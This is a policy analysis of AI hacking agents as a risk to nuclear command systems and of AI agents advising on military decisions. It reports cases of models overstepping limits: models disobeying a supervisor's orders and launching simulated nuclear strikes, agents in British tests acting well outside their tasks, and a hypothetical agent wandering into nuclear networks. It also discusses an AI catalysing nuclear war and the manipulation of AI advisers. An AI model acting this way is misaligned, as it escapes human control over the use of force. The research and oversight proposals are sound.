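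There is no public case of an AI agent compromising a nuclear command system. The agent-driven intrusions that Anthropic, Google and the Swiss government have described hit companies, public bodies and infrastructure operators. The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, because a state that found an intruder in its nuclear systems would probably keep it secret. Published assessments therefore rely mostly on the general design of these systems and on how states have behaved in past crises.

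### Reasons to think exposure is low

James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that the networks involved in nuclear operations are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere. He quotes three Russian experts, including a former general in the missile forces, who thought their country's command systems were probably not vulnerable to cyber attack because they were isolated and highly protected. Another influential Russian scholar disagreed and called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. Acton thinks isolation helps but is hard to make perfect.

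Old and unusual equipment also hinders attackers. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, recalls that nuclear command once ran on floppy disks and analogue processors, and some old equipment remains in use. Attackers usually have to tailor their software to such a target, and Acton notes that they can't normally test it first. They can build a simulation, but its accuracy depends on their intelligence about the real system. This probably handicaps agents in particular, because they rely heavily on trial and error, and one failed attempt in a nuclear network could reveal the whole operation.

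Redundancy means that breaking one system rarely disables a whole function. Suppose a state has five independent ways to send an order, and an attacker has a 20% chance of blocking each one when it is needed. The chance of blocking all five is about one in 3,000. Acton calls a permanent "kill switch" for an enemy's nuclear command fanciful, and thinks a cyber attack could at best act as a "pause button" that delays a response. A pause could still be very dangerous if missiles were already on their way.

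People at each stage can also question a strange message or reading, as Petrov did in 1983. Schneider reports that, in the evidence so far, people have been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially those caused by cyber weaknesses. This caution should make a false warning less likely to start a war.

### Reasons to think exposure is rising

The United States is replacing or updating nearly all of its nuclear forces, at an estimated cost of at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. Cortino and Murphy warn that the new communications rely on internet-like networks and digital services, which may not have been tested for every wartime condition. Some of the infrastructure is commercial, and newer systems are more familiar to hackers, and presumably to AI models, than equipment from the 1960s. But digital systems are easier to monitor and repair, and designers can build in security from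 the start, so modernisation need not increase overall exposure.

Schneider thinks the effect depends on how the network is structured. Warning now draws on many sensors, so losing any one of them does less harm. States have also centralized the processing of that data, which is more efficient but puts more of the warning system at risk at once. She considers damage to trust more likely than outright destruction. Officers who learn that some of their information is false, but not which part, may stop believing any of it.

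An attack through a supplier can undo some of the benefit of redundancy. The one-in-3,000 figure applies only if the five ways of sending an order have nothing in common. If all five shared a part, and an attacker had a 2% chance of disabling them through a flaw in it, the risk of losing all five would be at least 2%, more than 60 times higher. Schneider says attacks through suppliers are extremely difficult and take years of planning. Agents might shorten that work, but this is speculation, and the supply-chain attack in the British test of July 2026 failed.

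Many systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. According to Acton, every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft, missiles or other delivery systems that can carry either kind of weapon, and the United States also uses some of its warning and communication systems for both kinds of forces. In a conventional war, an attacker with no interest in nuclear weapons has good reasons to target such systems.

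The arguments that exposure is low are strongest for the scenario most people imagine, in which a hacker launches a missile or stops a president from launching one. Schneider doubts that cyber operations will have the "Armageddon effects" that many fear. The arguments that exposure is rising are more convincing for the information used in nuclear decisions, much of which comes from systems also used for other purposes.

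### When spying looks like preparation for an attack

An intruder could help start a nuclear war without gaining access to a weapon. Acton (2018) made the underlying argument in *International Security*, describing the "entanglement" of nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities. A state that attacks an enemy's conventional forces may damage systems that the enemy's nuclear forces also use, and the enemy may conclude that its nuclear forces were the real target. His 2020 essay applies this argument to hacking.

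Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis, and one breaks into the other's military network to track its conventional forces. The network also carries nuclear warnings, so when the victim discovers the intrusion, it has to decide quickly whether the intruder is copying data or preparing to shut the network down. But working out what the intruder's software does takes time. Even if the software can only copy data, the intruder could use the same opening for an attack until the victim finds and closes it. The intruder might still think of this as routine spying, but a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate might disperse its missiles, make nuclear threats or, at worst, use a nuclear weapon first.

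The victim's fear might be justified. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which examines a possible crisis between the United States and China, points out that most cyber attacks need preparation inside the target's network. The network's operator often cannot tell this preparation from spying. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, adds that rivals have reasons to do both, because they want intelligence in peacetime and a way to weaken the other side's nuclear forces in war.

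States also spy on each other's nuclear forces by satellite, but a government usually can't tell whether its camouflage has worked. If it finds an intruder in its command network, however, it knows that at least some of its defences have failed.

Acton expects states to react differently. China and Russia already worry that the United States could disarm them, so they might read American spying as the start of an attempt to do so. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but it could make another mistake, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". If it wrongly believed that Russia was hacking its early-warning system during a conventional war, it might conclude that Russia wanted to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike.

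An intrusion could mislead its victim in two other ways. Malware meant for a conventional network could spread by accident to a nuclear one, or the victim could blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that somebody had hacked its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel.

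Fear of hacking can do harm even if nobody breaks in. An attack on a command system might go undetected, so a nervous government could blame an ordinary breakdown on its enemy. Acton also worries that states might act in peacetime to make sure their weapons would work, for example by removing electronic locks that someone might hack or letting more junior officers order a launch if communications failed. Both measures would help a valid order get through but make an unauthorised launch more likely.

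The main evidence against Acton's argument is that states have mostly reacted calmly to hacking. Schneider reviews studies of past cyber operations, war games and survey experiments, and reports that cyber operations do not correlate with more violent crises. The damage is often temporary, and people seem to react less emotionally to hacking than to more visible uses of force. She also thinks much of the writing on cyber operations and nuclear stability rests on unfounded assumptions. Her evidence is a good reason to doubt that a typical intrusion would cause escalation, but it is weaker for an intrusion into nuclear command discovered during a crisis, because researchers have few if any real cases of that to study.

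### More intrusions, at greater speed and with less supervision

Acton's articles came out before capable hacking agents existed, so applying them to agents is mostly inference, though a few recent sources make part of the connection. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled attacks could harass parts of NC3 in ways that look like an attack on American capabilities, and that the wrong country might be blamed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop whose participants noted that AI-enabled attacks on conventional systems have strategic implications. States are also interested in using agents. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents showing that the US military is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries.

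If agents make intrusions easier, there will probably be more of them, and a victim will be more likely to discover one during a crisis. Suppose each intrusion into a shared military network has a 1% chance of being discovered during a particular crisis. With ten intrusions, the chance of at least one discovery is about 10%, but with 200 it is 87%. More frequent discoveries could also make each one less alarming, since a government that finds intruders every week has less reason to treat the latest as a sign of war. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. Governments might get used to finding intruders in an ordinary logistics network, but probably not in one that carries nuclear warnings.

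More attackers would also make it harder to tell who is behind an intrusion. If a rival state carries out 80% of the intrusions into a network, blaming it by default is wrong one time in five. If criminals and other states get agents and the rival's share falls to 20%, blaming it by default would be wrong four times in five.

Speed matters because investigators become more accurate with time, but leaders in a crisis may have to act before the investigation is finished. An agent might explore in hours what would take a human team months, and to the victim that burst of activity could look like the last stage before an attack. Defenders could also use agents to analyse malicious software faster, which would ease one of the main problems Acton identifies, but analysing the software can't show what the government behind it plans to do next.

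Some analysts also worry that, in the least supervised intrusions, an agent might stray into a nuclear-related system and carry on if the system seemed useful for its task, whereas a human operator might recognise it and leave. In the British tests, several agents acted well outside their tasks. Acton wants the president personally to decide on any American cyber operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces or command systems. The president can't make that decision if an agent picks its own path through a network and nobody sees where it is going. Technical limits on the agent would help, but to set them its operators would have to know which of the enemy's systems had a nuclear role, and with shared systems they often might not.

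*Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) considers an AI system as the third party in a "catalytic" war, in which an outsider deliberately draws two nuclear-armed states into conflict. Panda had not seen anyone else write about the idea and presents it as something to think through. Nothing like it has happened, and the agent would have to break in and also mislead two governments that have strong reasons to check before they act.

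### What governments could test and disclose

Attackers could also try to deceive an agent that a government had placed inside a command system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that an attacker might take over AI decision tools, distort the analysis of early warnings or make a model leak secrets, and that the problem could spread unnoticed because large models are hard to inspect. Deceiving an agent that summarises warnings could mislead a president, which is more dangerous than misleading a mechanic through an agent that can only read maintenance records. Some participants in the 2025 workshop suggested physically separating systems so that agents could not spread between them, but officers would still receive bad advice from a compromised agent.

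The workshop's participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear command. The Federation's memo proposes creating a standard risk assessment. STRATCOM, DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration (which maintains the warheads) and two Pentagon policy offices would write the assessment, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would carry it out. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal.

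The assessment would cover three kinds of failure. Testers would measure how often a model gives false answers under realistic conditions, using data from the job it would do, including some secret data. They would watch officers use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they trusted it too much. They would also stage attacks on the system and observe how the software and its operators responded. A model that studies ageing warheads would face less strict oversight than one that helps to interpret a warning.

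These tests are sensible, but they concern AI that the United States chooses to install. They would not show how well a command system without AI would withstand an attacker's agents. The same organisations could test this by running agents against a sealed copy of a whole function, such as warning, with its usual defenders on duty. They would record whether the function kept working, how soon the defenders noticed the agents, and whether the defenders could tell spying from preparation for an attack. The entanglement argument is another reason to include the neighbouring conventional systems, as Shanahan recommends.

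A government could not safely publish the flaws it found in its nuclear safeguards. Even publishing a pass or fail would be a problem, because a fail could encourage an enemy, and if governments published only the passes, everyone would take a missing result as a fail. It might be better to publish the method, the date and the names of the independent reviewers, and give the results to legislators in secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind. Just knowing which countries had done so would be useful to outsiders.

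Researchers could test the entanglement argument without touching a real network. They could give teams of current and former officials the same crisis scenario, including the discovery of an intrusion, and tell half the teams that unsupervised agents often enter such networks. If 40% of the teams not told this recommended raising the nuclear alert level, and 20% of the teams told it did, about 80 teams in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. That many qualified people would be hard to find in one country, and Chinese or Russian officials might react quite differently from American ones.

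Governments could also reduce the danger before they know how large it is. Acton suggests that states assure one another that only a head of state or government can approve a cyber operation against nuclear forces or command systems, including shared networks. Rivals could not verify the promise directly, but they might detect a violation and respond in kind. A modest precedent is the 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi not to hack to steal business secrets for commercial advantage. Three years later, American counterintelligence officials judged that Chinese cyber activity was below its earlier level. An assurance about nuclear systems would now need to cover agents, and each government would have to accept responsibility for its own agents in whatever networks they enter.

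## What agents do when they advise on military and nuclear decisions

An agent's mistakes can reach a commander through ordinary staff work even if no one has broken into the network. The danger depends on how good the advice is and on whether the people who approve it can tell when it is wrong.

### Which systems are in use

Most of the public information is American, and much of it comes from press releases. The clearest example of a system in wide use is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT were added on August 31, 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. In September, more than two million people used the portal in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than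 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

Users have also built more than half a million custom agents there. That figure comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, which supplies the tool for building them. The figure doesn't show how many of the agents are still in use, or how many are just a chatbot with saved instructions.

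Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, supplies AI agents for military planning to the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of material promoting a guide by the AI company Scale AI, reports that planning teams finished their mission analysis 36% faster in an independent test and that their work was at least as good as the control groups'. The summary does not name the organisation that ran the test, so outsiders cannot check the result.

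The Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is even closer to the use of force. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence continuously and give commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The Pentagon says the network does not select targets autonomously. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the network keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision" (quoted in CDO Magazine).

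Other projects are at an earlier stage. During the war with Iran, technical experts worked beside US Transportation Command staff and prototyped dozens of apps (Vincent, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, 2026). Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole network-defence team of agents (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026).

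The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command focuses mainly on drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in September 2026, and a Pentagon memo of November 30 sets a target of October 1, 2027 for it to begin operating. Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress.

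| System | Stage | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | In wide use | Documents, planning and administration |
| Thunderforge | Reportedly in use at two commands, with one favourable test | Mission analysis and simulation |
| Agent Network | Launched in June 2026 | Turning intelligence into targeting options |
| Transportation Command apps | Prototypes | Moving troops and supplies |
| Army Cyber Command's team of agents | Design, though the command already uses some agents | Defending networks |
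| Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned for October 2027 | Drones and other unmanned systems |

None of these announcements gives an agent a role in nuclear command. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) lists the Pacific, Southern and European Commands as the Agent Network's partners in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. STRATCOM, which runs the nuclear forces, is not among them.

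But the Pentagon does not fully separate conventional and nuclear command. Fujimoto and Benz point out that its 2022 strategy for joint command relies on AI to interpret incoming information and includes integrating nuclear command as one of its five lines of effort. The Department of War also lists Project Grant, which aims to turn deterrence from "static postures" into "dynamic pressure". That description could cover nuclear deterrence, conventional deterrence or both.

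### Models in simulated crises

Researchers can't observe an agent advising a president in a nuclear crisis, so they test models in simulated ones. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, control eight countries in 14-day simulations. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models chose violent or nuclear escalation on rare occasions.

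Those models are now outdated, but newer ones have behaved similarly. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 later models by Xu and colleagues, in which models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation at King's College London, described in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

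In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, which would hit the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation, to represent accidents, replaced its moves with more severe ones. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

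GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline and in 17% of those that didn't. It won 75% of its games against the other two models when there was a deadline, and none when there wasn't. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reports less alarming results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

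In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Answers also varied between runs of the same prompt. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

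The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added sentences did. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. The added sentences raised the rate by at most eight percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three of the eight models.

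In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tested ways to reduce escalation in Rivera and colleagues' game. They used a single small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version of the game ten times. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut it by 48%. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

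With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell from 0.08 per country in each game to zero, or from about six to none over ten games with eight countries each. Escalation scores still rose during the two weeks, but they reached 6.5 on the last day instead of 11.1.

### Why the same model can look cautious or reckless

GPT-5.2 was tested in both the Payne study and the benchmark, so the choice of models alone cannot explain why the results differ. In Payne's games it used tactical nuclear weapons 64% of the time, but in the benchmark it recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation.

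Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games with at least one nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one, which is half of the 95% that Payne found.

The models also had different jobs. Payne's models played leaders in a contest with a winner and a loser, and in some scenarios they were told that an opportunity might not come again. A model that lost had failed at its task. In the benchmark, models gave one recommendation and there was no winner. A real adviser's instructions could resemble either task, and the same agent might give quite different advice when told to "find a way to win by Friday" than when told to "set out the options."

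Results also depend on which actions the models can choose from. Two of the five options in the benchmark's escalation scenarios were nuclear, so random picks would be nuclear 40% of the time. All eight models chose nuclear options much less often than that. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to some of these prompts and reran them, models chose it in 19% of answers. In those answers, they usually proposed combining the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, or attached conditions to one of them.

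Elbaum and Panter scored actions on a scale from as low as −2 for peaceful actions to as high as 60 for nuclear ones, so a 57% lower score does not mean that war was 57% less likely. Nor does it show that the advice was better, because they did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model, and its opponents took advantage of that. An agent instructed always to favour calm could give a leader poor advice in a crisis where a firm response would prevent a war.

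All these studies take place in text, with no real lives at stake, and a human player might be reckless in the same game. A fair comparison needs people facing the same scenarios, which the benchmark lacks. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That result supports the concern about escalation, but the wargame used older models and a different crisis.

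These percentages are therefore a poor basis for predicting what an agent would do in a real command post. A military agent would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately. Their benchmark tested single answers, not agents. Payne's models acted over many turns, but only in a game.

Small changes can alter an agent's advice, which is probably the most useful finding for a commander. If an agent recommends a nuclear threat one day and no escalation the next, given the same facts, the staff should find out why before using either answer. Consistency alone isn't enough reason to trust an agent's advice, because Gemini, the benchmark's most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

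### Whether a person in the loop is enough

Human approval of an agent's advice protects against these problems only if the person can recognise bad advice and has time to reject it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

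The volunteers were not trained pilots, and no one's life depended on the result. But they had the information they needed to catch the mistakes, and an officer reading an agent's summary may not have that information.

People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make some officers worse at judging an agent's advice.

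In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. The operators were formally able to intervene, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system operated largely automatically and that they had been trained to trust its software. Patriot is not a language model, and several other failures contributed, including problems with identifying friendly aircraft.

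A planning agent can leave even less room for judgement, because it does so much before anyone sees a recommendation. Suppose an agent reads 2,000 reports and passes 20 to a commander. Even if the commander studies every page, they have seen only 1% of the reports. If the agent then drafts three options that all involve force, the commander can choose one without noticing that waiting was not among them. Human staff also leave things out, but a commander can ask several officers who have read different reports. If those officers all used the same agent, they may have missed the same things.

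The faster an agent makes recommendations, the harder it is for people to check them. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations a day, five of them wrong, and an officer needs 20 minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 33 hours. In an eight-hour shift, the officer can check 24, which would include about one of the five mistakes on average. Even if the officer catches 80% of the mistakes among those 24, about four of the five will get through with a person's approval. With three more officers, the team could check 96 of the 100, but this would use up some of the staff time the agent was supposed to save.

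It is hard to tell from a high approval rate alone whether an officer reviews recommendations carefully. An officer who approves 95 of 100 might have identified the five bad ones or rejected five at random. Planting a few deliberate mistakes among the recommendations makes it easier to tell which. Airport security services already use a similar method to test whether screeners notice weapons in X-ray images.

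Some signs suggest that the Pentagon is encouraging the use of AI faster than scrutiny of it. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes a poster there that reads "I want YOU to use AI". In June, officials spoke proudly of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). This is only an anecdote, and an official may have checked every word. But Congress uses such reports to oversee the armed forces, so a mistake that nobody caught could weaken that oversight.

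### The military reply

Supporters of military AI can reasonably answer that armed forces know how to manage risky equipment. They train people to use it, write rules for its use, and test it before relying on it. MeriTalk reports that the Agent Network's agents are to work under human supervision. Even Scale AI's promotional guide for commanders discusses automation bias and the risk that someone could manipulate an agent.

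In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Military officers are used to that kind of accountability. Elbaum and Panter argue that the armed forces will adopt these models anyway, so teaching staff to write better instructions is more useful than warning them against using the models. Their de-escalation instruction added fewer than 50 words.

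Training can also teach operators to trust a system too much, as it did with Patriot. Operators who see a system work correctly hundreds of times have good reason to trust it, and they may get no practice in rejecting its advice. Exercises should therefore include convincing mistakes by the agent. They should also include cases where the agent is right and the officer's first instinct is wrong, so that an officer can't pass by rejecting everything.

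Existing rules were written mainly for weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and realistic testing. A program that summarises intelligence or drafts plans is not a weapon, even if a commander relies on it to choose a target. Rules for such programs could require staff to show the original sources beside each summary and to record which options the agent rejected.

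Testing is the strongest part of the reply because it could show the critics are wrong. The Thunderforge result is encouraging, but a test with mostly good advice can't show what happens when the advice is bad. Testers also have to repeat their tests when the model changes, and a commercial provider may update its models several times a year.

### Misuse by authorised users

An agent might give bad advice because somebody with legitimate access wants it to. An official who favours a military strike could use an agent to make the case for it look stronger than it is. Officials selected convenient intelligence long before AI existed, but an agent could do it faster and make the result look like impartial analysis.

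The simplest way to manipulate the advice would be to exploit the instability in model answers that Jensen and colleagues measured. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an official who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The official could then show a superior only that answer. The wording of the question, the choice of documents, or the standing instructions of an agent that a whole staff shares could also tilt the result. The person who receives the advice might not notice anything unusual.

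There is no public case of an authorised user misusing an AI agent to influence a military or nuclear decision, so the evidence is indirect. In the benchmark and in Elbaum and Panter's game, added wording can push some models towards nuclear options or away from escalation, but neither study tested whether a commander would believe the resulting advice. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a misleading recommendation leaves no obvious damage to investigate.

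Model providers could refuse some uses, but the Pentagon does not want them to decide what its staff may do. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes, declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Vincent reports that a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon's actions were "illegal and baseless". The dispute was about what government policy may allow, so neither side's position would stop an individual official from distorting advice on a permitted subject.

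Automatic records of every question and answer would help more, because a reviewer could see that an official had asked five times and shown only one result. A second team could also ask the question in its own words, using documents it selected itself. Senior officers should not be able to delete the records or switch them off, since they may have the most to gain from a particular answer. These measures would also catch honest mistakes, and would be much easier than trying to build an agent that no one could mislead.

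### An experiment with officers

The most informative experiment would put teams of serving officers in a simulated command post and sometimes give them wrong advice. Researchers would randomly assign the teams to three groups. The first would receive a summary and a set of options labelled as an agent's work, the second would receive the same text labelled as the work of human staff, and the third would receive only the original reports. All the teams could open those reports, which would contain enough information to expose any mistake.

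Each team would work through several crises, some conventional and some involving a possible nuclear attack. The advice would be right in most of them, so that teams could not succeed by always distrusting it. In the rest, it would leave out an important report, treat a false alarm as real, or omit a sensible option. Some teams would have an hour and others ten minutes. The researchers would record each team's decision, whether it opened the original reports, and whether it considered any option that the advice had not listed.

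If 20% of teams without a summary and 50% of teams with an agent's summary made the wrong decision in the same crisis, about 39 teams per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Comparing three groups at one time limit would therefore take nearly 120 teams. That is a lot of officers, but the study would cost little compared with fielding a planning system. The armed forces could publish the error rates while keeping the scenarios secret.

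If both groups with summaries made the same mistakes, labelling AI use would not help much, and commanders would need better access to the original reports no matter who wrote the summary. If the only teams that did badly were those that believed they had an agent's advice, training in when to trust agents would be the obvious first step. If the mistakes largely disappeared when teams had an hour, an agent that saves staff time could make decisions safer, as long as commanders use that time to check its work.
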